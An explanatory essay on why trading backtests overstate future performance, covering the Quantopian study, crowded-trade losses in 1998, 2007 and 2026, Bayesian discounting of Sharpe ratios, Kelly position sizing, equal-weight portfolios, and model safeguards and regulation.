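Quantopian was a website where anyone could write a trading algorithm and backtest it. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), by four Quantopian employees, studied 888 algorithms with at least six months of data from after they were finished. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Readers have often taken this as proof that backtests are worthless.

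However, a low R² is unavoidable when the later record is so short. Suppose that each algorithm has a true Sharpe ratio that never changes, and that these ratios have a standard deviation of $s$ across algorithms. With $T_b$ years of backtest and $T_l$ years of later data, the measured ratios have error variances of about $1/T_b$ and $1/T_l$. The expected R² between them is then about

$$R^2 = \frac{s^4}{\left(s^2 + 1/T_b\right)\left(s^2 + 1/T_l\right)}$$

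This example uses assumed values, not Quantopian's data. With $s = 0.5$, five years of backtest and eight months of later data, the formula gives a ceiling of $0.0625/(0.45 \times 1.75)$, or about 0.08, even with perfectly persistent skill and no overfitting.

| Later data | Highest R² with five years of backtest |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 0.08 |
| 2 years | 0.19 |
| 5 years | 0.31 |
| 20 years | 0.46 |

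The observed R² is still below the 0.08 ceiling. Overfitting would explain the difference, but so would a smaller spread in skill. If the standard deviation of skill were 0.33 instead of 0.5, the ceiling would be about 0.025. We therefore cannot tell from the low R² whether the backtests were overfitted or the later records were too short.

Wiecki and colleagues found better evidence of overfitting when they looked at the number of backtests. The more often a user had tested an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. The winner of Quantopian's first contest described a more extreme case in the online discussion of the paper. The contest required a good backtest, so the winner searched the web for lists of the best-performing shares of the backtest period and had the algorithm buy them. It did very well in the one-month contest and very badly afterwards.

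The researchers also trained a machine-learning model on many features of the backtests, such as volatility and the largest loss. It predicted the later performance of algorithms withheld from its training with an R² of 0.17. Under the assumptions above, even someone who knew every algorithm's true Sharpe ratio would reach only 0.14. The model may have exceeded this because the true ratios vary more than assumed. But if the withheld algorithms traded in the same months as the others, it may also have learned which kinds of algorithm happened to do well in those months.

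In the same discussion, Wiecki advised users to withhold the latest six months of data, run a single test on them at the end, and drop any idea that does badly. Six months is too short for such a test. If doing badly means losing money, the test would reject about a quarter of algorithms with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and pass half of those with a true ratio of zero.

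## Market episodes in which many models failed together

In 1998, 2007 and 2026, funds that had built and tested their models separately suffered large losses within the same few days or weeks. They lost money partly because of what the other funds owned, which no fund could have found in its own backtest. The averages for hundreds of strategies also do not show how often those strategies lose money on the same days.

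### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund that serves wealthy and institutional investors and can borrow and sell short. John Meriwether, a former head of bond trading at Salomon Brothers, started it in 1994. One partner, Robert Merton, had shown that past prices give little information about average returns.

Long-Term Capital Management looked for pairs of similar securities at slightly different prices. It bought the cheaper one, sold the more expensive one short and waited for the gap to close. The gaps were small, so the fund borrowed heavily to earn a worthwhile return. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of capital and nearly $130 billion of assets.

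The fund estimated its risk from how much these gaps had varied in the past and how closely they had moved together. Philippe Jorion argued in *Risk Management Lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* (2000) that the fund relied too much on recent history, which had been calm. The fund aimed to be about as volatile as an ordinary share index, which at its size meant a standard deviation of about $45 million in daily profit and loss.

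Such estimates are very sensitive to correlations. If two bonds each have volatility $\sigma$ and their returns have correlation $\rho$, a position that is long one and short the other has volatility

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With a correlation of 0.98 this is $0.20\,\sigma$, and with 0.80 it is $0.63\,\sigma$. A fund that sized its position for the first correlation would have about three times the intended risk under the second. Jorion adds that the fund used the same estimates to choose its positions and to measure their risk, so it tended to hold the largest positions where it had underestimated the risk, much as a researcher who picks the best backtest tends to pick a lucky one.

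On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on its domestic debt. Investors in many countries sold anything risky or hard to trade and bought the safest government bonds. Long-Term Capital Management traded pairs of securities and mostly owned the less popular one in each pair, so trades that had seemed unrelated lost money together. The fund lost about $1.8 billion in August, or 44% of its capital. That loss was more than eight times the monthly standard deviation implied by a daily standard deviation of $45 million.

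Borrowing turns such losses into forced sales. Suppose a fund has 100 of assets, 96 of debt and 4 of capital. A 1% fall in its assets leaves it with 99 of assets and 3 of capital. To bring assets back to 25 times capital, it has to sell 24, almost a quarter of the portfolio. Other firms held many of the same trades, and Salomon Brothers had begun closing its American bond-arbitrage desk in July. Every sale widened the gaps and added to the losses of everyone still holding the trades.

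In September 1998, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together fourteen banks and brokers, which put $3.6 billion into Long-Term Capital Management and took control of it. The fund earned about 10% over the following year, and the banks had their money back by early 2000. Many of the price gaps the fund had bet on eventually narrowed, so its larger mistake was underestimating how wide they could become first.

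### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several quantitative funds that bought some American shares and shorted others had the worst losses in their history, even though the S&P 500 ended the week slightly higher. Khandani and Lo quote David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, as describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, we would not expect even one such day in the lifetime of the universe. The standard deviation must have been wrong for that week, even if it described the previous months well.

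Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, could not see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. With $N$ shares, the weight of share $i$ is

$$w_i = -\frac{1}{N}\left(r_i - \bar r\right)$$

where $r_i$ is its return on the previous day and $\bar r$ is the average return of all the shares. Before costs, the strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, as one would expect if more and more money was chasing the same reversals. A fund could make up for the decline by borrowing more. The last column of the table assumes $4 of long positions and $4 of short positions for each dollar of capital.

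| Day in August 2007 | Simulated return | With borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.7% |

A fund that kept its positions for all four days lost about 7%, while one that closed them on Thursday evening lost 25% and missed the rebound.

Khandani and Lo think that one or more large quantitative portfolios had to be sold quickly, probably by a multi-strategy fund or a bank's trading desk that needed to raise cash or reduce risk. The original losses may have come from mortgage investments, which were falling in value that summer and were harder to sell than shares. Closing these portfolios lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had shorted. Those funds then reached their own limits on losses and borrowing, and they sold too.

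In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) use records of individual trades to date the events. Funds had been reducing their positions throughout July. A first burst of selling lasted from 10:45 to 11:30 on 1 August, and a longer one ran from the opening on 6 August until 1 pm. Market makers, who buy when others are in a hurry to sell and profit when the price recovers, also began withdrawing capital on 8 August. A simulated market-making strategy lost money that week but was profitable before and after, which suggests that the selling pressure lasted longer than usual.

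This evidence is indirect. Khandani and Lo did not identify the first seller, and they call their explanation a set of conjectures. The rebound on 10 August is the best reason to believe it, because prices should recover when a forced seller has finished, whereas bad news about hundreds of companies would not normally reverse in a day. But the recovery was only partial, and the 2011 paper, which simulated portfolios based on five common valuation measures, found signs of disruption until the end of the year.

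A longer backtest would not have given much warning. Khandani and Lo ran the same simple strategy through August 1998, and it had no comparable losses. An investor could easily have concluded that the strategy was safe in a hedge-fund crisis.

### Losses in 2026

The most detailed figures for 2026 come from Goldman Sachs, whose prime brokerage business lends to hedge funds and handles their trades. In July, hedge funds sold $23 billion of technology shares in a rapid unwind. International Business Times' *Goldman Sachs Says Hedge Funds Had Their Worst Underperformed Against The S&P 500* (2026) reports that they trailed the S&P 500 by more than in any month for over twenty years. That comparison covers all hedge funds. Systematic funds, which trade by algorithm, lost more than 0.8% on 28 July alone, according to Goldman's data.

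October was worse for them. Reuters' *Trend hedge funds saw worst week since 2024 as AI stocks fell* (2026) reports that systematic long-short funds lost 2% in the week to 23 October, during a sell-off driven by doubts about spending on artificial intelligence. That left them down 1.1% for the month and up 18.7% for the year. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* cites Goldman figures showing that they lost 3.6% over the whole of October, while fundamental funds, where people choose the shares, lost 3.5%. It was the first month since Goldman began tracking them in 2016 in which both groups lost more than 3%. If the two reports cover the same funds, the systematic ones lost another 2.5% in the last week of October and were still up about 16% for the year.

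Goldman also counted the days on which fundamental, systematic and multi-strategy funds each fell by more than 0.8%. There were none between the Covid crash and the end of 2025. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), an article on the website HedgeCo, lists three in 2026, on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October.

The last of these, 15 October, is doubtful. 许超 (Xu Chao, 2026), in *今年第三次！对冲基金重现“疫情以来罕见同步暴跌”*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports from Goldman's data that fundamental funds had recovered to a loss of 0.5% by the close that day. The count may therefore rest on a figure from earlier in the day. On 22 October the three groups lost 1.4%, 1.3% and 1.9%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer broadest daily losses since Covid as tech stocks tumble*. That brought the count to three using closing figures, or four if 15 October is included.

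Xu quotes Marco Laicini of Goldman, who argued that three once-in-five-years events in ten months mean that funds' risk models underestimate extreme losses. If such days were independent and occurred once every five years on average, the probability of three or more in ten months would be about 0.07%. That is too low to attribute to chance, although Goldman presumably chose the 0.8% threshold after seeing the losses, and starting the count after Covid leaves out the previous cluster.

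Price moves on 15 October also fit a shared unwind. By mid-morning, the shares that hedge funds most commonly owned had fallen by 1.8 standard deviations, while those they most commonly shorted had risen by 1.2. Funds would produce this pattern by selling what they own and buying back what they have shorted. But some of October's losses may not have come from forced selling. Goldman's technology analyst Peter Callahan thought that July had mainly been a clear-out of positions, while in October investors also doubted how companies would finance their spending on AI. Prices that fall for such reasons may not recover. Over the month, funds also bought healthcare and property shares, which looks more like choosing between industries than a general fire sale.

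Quantitative funds in China lost much more, but mostly because the market fell. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, gives figures from the broker China Merchants Futures. All six types of fund that only buy shares fell by more than 10% in October, and those tied to the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies, fell by 16.7%. All six types also did worse than their indexes, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and market-neutral funds, which hedge against the index, lost 3% to 5%. These two results are better evidence about the models than the total losses. Over the year to October, however, funds tied to the CSI 2000 were still 18.5 percentage points ahead of it.

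Some funds have rules that require them to sell when volatility rises. A volatility-control fund with a 10% target is fully invested when market volatility is 10% and only half invested when it is 20%. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reports that such funds sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and late November. Large sales can make prices swing more, which then requires the funds to sell more.

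### Why separate backtests miss the danger

A backtest simulates one small trader in a market where everyone else does what they did in the past. Even a backtest that accounts for the trader's own effect on prices leaves out how other funds would react if they suffered the same loss.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a group of funds owns $H$ billion dollars of the same shares, and each fund keeps its assets at $L$ times its capital. If the shares fall by a fraction $x$, the funds have to sell $(L-1)xH$ to restore that ratio, as in the earlier example, where a 1% loss forced a sale of 24%. If each billion dollars of sales lowers the price by a fraction $k$, the sales cause a further fall of $qx$, with

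$$q = k\,(L-1)\,H$$

That fall forces more sales, which cause a fall of $q^2x$, and so on. Treating $H$ as constant, the total fall is

$$x\,(1 + q + q^2 + \dots) = \frac{x}{1-q}$$

when $q$ is below one. If $q$ is one or more, the selling continues until outside buyers step in or the funds have nothing left to sell.

Suppose 100 funds each own $0.5 billion of the shares, with assets of five times capital, and each billion dollars of sales lowers prices by 0.3%. For one fund alone, $q$ is 0.006 and a 2% fall becomes 2.01%, but for all 100 together, $q$ is 0.6 and the same fall becomes 5%. Each fund could therefore measure its own effect on prices correctly and still underestimate the loss by more than half.

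$H$ is missing from the data because funds keep their positions secret, and the price history may come from years when few funds used the strategy. A fund can guess $H$ and simulate the result, but the answer then depends on the guess rather than on the historical data. Good backtests can increase the danger by attracting more money to the same trades.

The same problem undermines diversification. Suppose an investor combines 20 strategies of equal volatility whose returns have an average correlation of 0.02. By the formula for the effective number of assets, they count as 14.5 independent bets. If they all depend on the same group of lenders and buyers, the correlation might rise to 0.8 in an unwind, reducing that number to 1.2. The combined portfolio would be 3.4 times as volatile, even if each strategy's volatility stayed the same. If this happened on only one day in a hundred, the correlation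 over the whole history would be about 0.03, so the investor would hardly notice. Bruno Schneller of Erlen Capital Management told Reuters in October 2026 that much of the hedge fund industry had in effect been trading one theme, even where portfolios looked very different on paper.

### Three crises do not give a failure rate

People remember 1998 and 2007 because the losses were large. The frequency of famous crises doesn't show how often crowded strategies fail, because nobody has a list of the crowded trades that ended without large losses. Calling a trade crowded is also easy after everyone has lost money on it. To estimate a useful failure rate, someone would have to measure crowding in advance across many strategies and then follow all of them.

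Picking out a bad period in hindsight also distorts the assessment of a single strategy. Over ten years, the worst month of a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is on average about 2.3 monthly standard deviations below zero. Judged by that month alone, the strategy is twice as likely to have no edge as to have a Sharpe ratio of 1. Almost any sound strategy would fail this test, so an investor has to count the other 119 months too.

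### How much a losing year should change our minds

If returns are normally distributed, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 earns less than the safe rate in 16% of years, and has a 58% chance of doing so at least once in five years. A losing year is therefore some evidence that a model is broken, but not proof, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is.

Let $z$ be the year's excess return divided by the strategy's volatility. If the strategy has no edge, $z$ comes from a bell curve centred on zero. If its Sharpe ratio is $S$, the curve is centred on $S$. Dividing the height of the first curve at $z$ by the height of the second gives the factor by which the year favours "no edge":

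$$\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{e^{-(z-S)^2/2}} = e^{S^2/2 - Sz}$$

Suppose an investor is 80% confident that a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 20% confident that it has no edge. With a volatility of 10%, a loss of 10% means $z = -1$, and the factor is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. Dividing the initial odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the edge by 4.5 gives 0.89 to 1, or a probability of 47%.

| Year's excess return, in standard deviations | Factor in favour of "no edge" | Belief in the edge, starting from 80% |
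|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.6 | 87% |
| 0 | 1.6 | 71% |
| −1 | 4.5 | 47% |
| −2 | 12.2 | 25% |

"No edge" here covers both a strategy that never worked and one that stopped working just before the year began. A single year's return is not enough to tell them apart, but the difference hardly matters for next year's returns.

The possibility of an unwind weakens the evidence that a loss provides against a strategy. Suppose that an unwind has a 10% chance of occurring each year, and that in such years the results of good and worthless strategies alike are centred on $z = -1$. The factor for a loss of one standard deviation then falls from 4.5 to 2.9, and the investor's belief in the edge falls from 80% to 58% instead of to 47%. An investor who knew that an unwind had occurred that year would have no reason to change the 80%.

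Any manager who has lost money can blame forced selling by others, so the investor should check whether similar funds lost money on the same days and whether the shares those funds owned fell while the shares they had shorted rose. A quick recovery in prices would also support the manager's explanation. Even if the explanation is correct, the investor should raise the estimate of the strategy's risk, because the backtest measured volatility in a period without such forced selling.

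## Deciding how much money to entrust to a model

How much money an investor should entrust to a model depends mainly on the model's future Sharpe ratio, which is usually lower than the Sharpe ratio in its backtest.

### Discounting a backtest with a prior

Suppose the investor believes, before seeing any results, that the true Sharpe ratios of strategies like this one are scattered around zero with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.3. Statisticians call such a belief a prior. The backtest then shows a ratio of 1 over $T = 10$ years, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.32. If both distributions are bell curves, Bayes' rule gives

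$$\text{best estimate} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 1/T}\times SR = \frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.10}\times 1 \approx 0.47$$

The investor should therefore expect less than half the backtested ratio, with a remaining uncertainty of about 0.22 either way. The table shows how the estimate depends on the prior and the length of the backtest when the backtested ratio is 1.

| Standard deviation of the prior | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
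|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

These estimates include no separate correction for selection, and whether they need one depends on how the researcher searched. If the researcher tried 45 unrelated strategies and the prior describes all of them correctly, 0.47 is still the right estimate for the best one, because the other 44 results contain no information about it. But if the 45 backtests were versions of one idea with the same true ratio and independent errors, luck alone would raise the best result by about 0.71 over ten years. Subtracting that leaves 0.29, which the prior reduces to about 0.23. Versions that resemble each other need a smaller correction.

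### Where the prior comes from

The live records of similar strategies, once corrected for noise, are the best source for a prior. Suppose many such strategies have each traded for five years, and their measured Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.54, or a variance of 0.29. Measurement error over five years accounts for 0.20 of that variance. The remaining 0.09 is the variance of the true ratios, so their standard deviation is 0.3. This calculation treats the errors as independent, so good or bad years shared across the strategies would distort it.

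A prior can be centred above zero. The strategies that banks sold to large investors had a median live ratio of 0.31. Rej and colleagues call ratios of 0.3 to 0.5 commonplace at funds that trade futures, where the ratio measures what a new strategy adds to the existing ones. A prior centred on 0.3 would raise the estimate in our example from 0.47 to 0.63. But both sets of figures come from strategies that firms had already chosen over others, so they are too high for an untested idea. Liu would also compare the backtest of a strategy that a bank markets with the backtests of similar products.

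Economists disagree about how sceptical the prior should be, and Liu's literature review cites both sides. Campbell Harvey and two co-authors argued in 2016 that researchers had tested so many factors that the usual thresholds could no longer separate real ones from false ones, while Jensen and colleagues found that most factors replicate. A backtest cannot show which side is right, and the choice of prior greatly changes the ratio an investor should expect. With ten years of data, a sceptic whose prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 would expect a ratio of 0.09, while an optimist whose prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 would expect 0.71.

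### The Kelly rule

In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out how much a gambler should stake to make money grow as fast as possible in the long run. For an investment with expected excess return $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$, an investor who always keeps $f$ times their capital in it can expect a yearly growth rate, above the safe rate, of about

$$g(f) = f\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}f^2\sigma^2$$

The second term is the cost of volatility. For example, a gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% turns 100 into 99. Doubling the position doubles the expected return but quadruples this cost, so growth is highest at $f = \mu/\sigma^2$.

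Under the rule, an investor who estimates an excess return of 6% and a volatility of 20% invests 1.5 times their capital, borrowing the extra half. If the estimate is right, their capital grows 4.5 percentage points a year faster than the safe rate. If the true excess return is 3%, the position earns 4.5% above the safe rate, but volatility reduces growth by the same amount, so the expected growth above the safe rate is zero. Such an error is easy to make, because even with 25 years of data at this volatility, the estimated return has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

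| Position | True return 6% | True return 3% | True return 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times capital (full Kelly) | +4.5% | 0.0% | −4.5% |
| 0.75 times capital (half) | +3.4% | +1.1% | −1.1% |
| 0.375 times capital (quarter) | +2.0% | +0.8% | −0.3% |

The full Kelly position has a yearly volatility equal to the estimated Sharpe ratio, so an investor who trusted the backtested ratio of 1 would choose a volatility of 100% a year. If the true ratio were 0.47, the capital would shrink by almost 3% a year relative to the safe asset. With a position based on the discounted ratio, it would grow by 11% a year relative to the safe asset, but with a volatility of 47%, which few investors could bear.

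### Betting a fraction of the Kelly position

Many investors who use the rule bet only a fraction of what it recommends. Betting half the recommended amount gives three quarters of the growth with half the volatility.

People often justify taking a position smaller than the growth-maximising one by saying they don't know the true return, $\mu$. That is a good reason if their estimate comes straight from a backtest. If they have already discounted the estimate, uncertainty about the return does not reduce the growth-maximising position any further, because growth for a given position rises linearly with $\mu$ and so only the average of the possible values of $\mu$ matters.

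The better reason is the size of the losses along the way. With returns that follow a bell curve, an investor who holds a fraction $c$ of the true Kelly position has a probability of

$$x^{\,2/c-1}$$

of ever falling to a share $x$ of the starting capital, measured against the safe asset. The chance of losing half is 50% with the full position and 12.5% with half of it.

Suppose an investor wants at most a 10% chance of ever being down 20%. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.47, the investor can take about 18% of the Kelly position, which has a volatility of roughly 8% a year. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty about the ratio raises the chance of such a loss from 10% to about 18%. An investor who applied the same rule to the undiscounted ratio of 1 would take more than twice the risk and, if the true ratio were 0.47, would have a 38% chance of losing 20%.

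The formulas also assume that prices never jump and that the investor can always adjust the position. Both assumptions fail when many funds exit the same trades at once, so the position should be even smaller if similar funds hold the same shares.

### Equal weights against optimised weights

Estimation errors do more damage when an investor divides money among many assets or models. Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 how to find the weights with the highest Sharpe ratio from the assets' average returns, volatilities and correlations. But the investor has to estimate those numbers, and small errors can change the weights greatly.

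The draft paper *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an example of two assets that both return 8% a year, with a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The best weights are 50% each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula gives a weight of 635% for that asset and a short position of 535% in the second. With actual data for national stock markets, the weight on a world index ranged from −148,195% to +116,828%.

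*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 ways of choosing portfolio weights with putting an equal share into each asset. None of the 14, including those designed to reduce estimation error, did consistently better than equal weights across seven data sets. In a draft of the paper, one of these methods started from a prior in which the investor had 50% confidence in a standard theory of asset prices, and its Sharpe ratio was lower than that of equal weights in every data set. Methods that ignored average returns, minimised risk and limited short selling were among the best.

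The draft also calculates how much data optimised weights need. Let $S_*$ be the monthly Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio, $S_{ew}$ that of equal weights, $N$ the number of assets and $M$ the number of months of data. Estimating the average returns costs the investor about $N/M$, measured in units of the squared Sharpe ratio. If the volatilities and correlations are known, optimised weights therefore win on average only when

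$$M > \frac{N}{S_*^2 - S_{ew}^2}$$

For 25 assets, with ratios of 0.15 and 0.12 based on the US stock market, this gives about 3,090 months, or more than 250 years. With ratios of 0.40 and 0.20, the same 25 assets need just over 200 months, so the widely quoted figure of 3,000 months depends on equal weights already being close to the best.

Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, reach nearly the same number from a different formula. They assume that the best possible yearly Sharpe ratio is 0.5 and that equal weights achieve 85% of it. Optimised weights on 25 assets would need 3,205 months of data to match equal weights. With the ten years of data that researchers typically use, the formula implies that optimised weights achieve only about 27% of the best ratio. Yuan and Zhou also prove that if a single factor drives all returns and the other risks cancel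 out, equal weights become optimal as the number of assets grows. Real markets have more than one factor, so the proof explains why equal weights are hard to beat but doesn't show that beating them is impossible.

Errors in the volatilities and correlations do much less harm. *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks* (Bongiorno, Manolakis and Mantegna, 2025) gives a formula for how much estimation error raises the volatility of a portfolio chosen only to minimize volatility. With 25 assets and 120 months of normally distributed returns, the increase is about 12%.

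### Shrinkage and learned allocation

One reply to DeMiguel and colleagues is to mix the two approaches by starting from equal weights and moving part of the way towards the optimised ones, much as the prior above moves a backtested ratio part of the way towards zero. Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins report that such a mixture, with suitable shrinkage, performed well whatever the investor's risk aversion. Yuan and Zhou found that mixing helps when there are few assets relative to the length of the data. With many assets, they got better results by adding portfolios based on machine-learning forecasts, but they warn that those forecasts may stop working. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison and found that equal weights were still hard to beat, though more methods now did so.

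Neural networks can also choose portfolio weights directly. Bongiorno and colleagues trained one to minimise volatility and tested it on 1,000 American shares from 2000 to 2024, using a new version of the network for each year. It achieved lower volatility and higher Sharpe ratios than the best established methods, even after realistic trading costs. This is one of the more credible results for learned allocation, because the network has to predict only risk, the test is long, and the sample includes companies that later disappeared.

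The evidence is weaker for networks that are also trained to increase returns. *DeePM* (2026) reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.93 after costs, compared with 0.47 for a conventional optimiser that penalises trading. *Financially Guided Deep Portfolio Optimization* (Fernandes, 2026) reports that the best of several networks achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.29 and beat an equally weighted portfolio of 50 large American companies. But that test covers only 2022 and 2023, and a Sharpe ratio estimated from two years of returns has a standard error of about 0.7.

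In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) give a better idea of how much such results vary. They trained the same kind of network 100 times to choose 15 of 103 Taiwanese shares each day, and tested every version from January 2025 to July 2026.

| Strategy | Return after trading costs |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, never rebalanced | +240.1% |
| Equal weights, rebalanced daily | +218.1% |
| Trained networks (median of 100) | +189.7% |
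| Random choices with the same amount of trading (median of 200) | +189.1% |
| The 15 shares with the highest return over the past 60 days | +308.4% |

Only 29 of the 100 networks beat an equal-weighted portfolio that was never rebalanced, and 36 beat the rebalanced version. The shares the networks chose earned 1.5 basis points a day more than the average share, but trading costs were 2.8 basis points a day. After Lin and colleagues tuned the settings, the median excess return in the validation years rose from 6.0% to 13.3%. The number of networks that beat the unrebalanced portfolio in the test rose only from 29 to 35, which could easily be chance.

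Five runs with the same random seed differed by as much as 390 percentage points, so a researcher who trained just one network could have reported a very different result. But all 100 networks traded over the same eighteen months, so the study is not strong evidence about other periods. The success of the simple rule is even weaker evidence, because Lin and colleagues chose it knowing that it had worked in those months. The data also leave out companies that failed, which inflates every return in the table.

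The review *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) recommends comparing any complicated allocator with equal weights, the market portfolio, a simple rule that adjusts for volatility, a simple rule that trades rarely, and not trading at all.

### A claim that one year of data can check

Banks have to make forecasts that their supervisors can check within a year. Each day, a bank uses a risk model to estimate its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Under the Basel Committee's international standards for bank regulation, supervisors count how often the actual loss exceeded this estimate over 250 trading days. A correct model averages 2.5 of these breaches. Supervisors accept up to four, usually require the bank to hold more capital if there are five to nine, and presume that the model is faulty if there are ten or more.

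| Share of days the model really covers | Chance of four or fewer breaches |
|---|---|
| 99% | 89% |
| 98% | 44% |
| 97% | 13% |
| 95% | 0.5% |

The test reliably catches a model with five times as many breaches as predicted. A model with twice as many passes 44% of the time, and a correct model fails 11% of the time. Supervisors would need about 800 trading days, or just over three years, to detect true coverage of 98% four times out of five with a 5% chance of rejecting a correct model. By comparison, detecting a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 takes 31 years.

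Even a perfect score doesn't show that the bank's trades make money. The test only counts breaches, so a loss just above the limit counts the same as one ten times as large, and it makes no difference whether the breaches all came in the same week. An investor can still ask for daily loss forecasts from any trading model, because every position size calculated from a wrong estimate of risk will be wrong too.

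### What different safeguards catch

Investors can limit the damage from a bad model in several ways, which catch different errors.

| Safeguard | Errors it catches well | Errors it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staged funding | Software faults, leaked data, underestimated costs | A missing edge, price impact at full size |
| Preset stopping rule | Large, persistent losses | Slow decay of a good strategy |
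| Position and loss limits | Oversized orders, excessive borrowing | Price jumps, many small losses |
| Human review | Changes that have not yet affected the data | Small differences in performance |

Staged funding means running the model first without money, then with a little, and increasing the amount if all goes well. It works best for errors that show up on every trade. Suppose the backtest assumed costs of 5 basis points per trade, but the true average is 10, with a standard deviation of 50 across trades. After 1,000 trades, which might take a month, the measured average has a standard error of 1.6 basis points, so the 5-point gap is obvious.

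Early profits are much less informative. If the investor adds money after any profitable six months, half of worthless strategies will qualify, along with 64% of strategies with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Small orders also move prices less than large ones, so the investor cannot learn from the first stage what trading will cost at full size.

Many users of AI trading agents may be starting with small amounts. The review cites a July 2026 filing in which the broker Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 accounts for such agents, holding more than $100 million in total. That averages roughly $1,000 per account, though some of the accounts may be empty or inactive.

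A stopping rule closes the strategy when its losses reach a fixed level. The next table shows how often a strategy with 10% volatility reaches that level within five years, with losses measured from the starting value.

| True Sharpe ratio | Stop at a loss of 10% | Stop at a loss of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 91% | 75% |
| 0 | 65% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 10% |
| 1 | 13% | 2% |

The tighter rule closes more of the worthless strategies but also a third of those with a ratio of 0.5. Every level keeps some worthless strategies or closes some good ones, so the investor has to decide which error is more expensive. Deciding in advance is best, because after a loss it is easy to find a reason to keep the model running for another month.

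A model that passes a statistical test still needs limits on its losses. The protocol of Benhamou and colleagues promotes a trading rule once enough evidence has accumulated, but it caps each day's result before adding it to the score. The score can therefore understate a rare, very large loss. They recommend treating a promotion as a request for permission to trade, after which other checks can still block an order or reduce its size. Missing prices or a change in the code should halt trading until a person has resolved the problem.

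*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* recommends keeping the limits on a model's trading outside the model's control. These limits include a list of permitted investments, caps on position size and borrowing, and a shutdown switch that works regardless of what the model does. They can stop a faulty program from placing enormous orders, but they cannot guarantee a maximum loss, because the price may jump past the level at which the investor meant to sell.

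People can act on information that is not yet in the data. A reviewer who reads that a regulator will abolish a rule can stop a strategy that depends on that rule before the first loss. But after a bad year, reviewers cannot tell a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from zero any better than a statistical test can. They may also intervene at the wrong moment, such as by selling just before a rebound like that of August 2007. If managers can override the model, the investor should keep a record of what the model would have earned without their interventions.

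### Rules on validating models

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models, a 2011 letter, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends that banks validate a model before first using it, monitor it afterwards, and have it challenged by independent experts with enough influence to get it changed. A bank that urgently needs a model can use it in a limited way before validation is complete. Banks should also consider whether several models could fail together because they rely on the same data or assumptions.

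The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to request information on how banks use AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

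Since 2018, EU law has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to test each algorithm before using it and to set limits in advance on the number of instruments it trades, its orders and its positions. Firms must also be able to cancel all its orders at once, and must review and validate their systems every year. The UK copied these rules into its law when it left the EU. Since May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has also expected banks that calculate capital requirements with their own models to have them validated independently. These rules protect banks and keep markets orderly, but an algorithm that steadily loses money could satisfy all of them.

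### Rules on advertising backtests

Since November 2022, investment advisers in the United States have had to follow the Securities and Exchange Commission's Marketing Rule, which treats a backtest as hypothetical performance. An adviser who advertises one needs policies to ensure it is relevant to the intended audience's finances and goals, and must explain its assumptions, risks and limitations. In practice, this makes it difficult to show backtests to the general public. According to Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule*, most enforcement cases under the rule have involved hypothetical performance.

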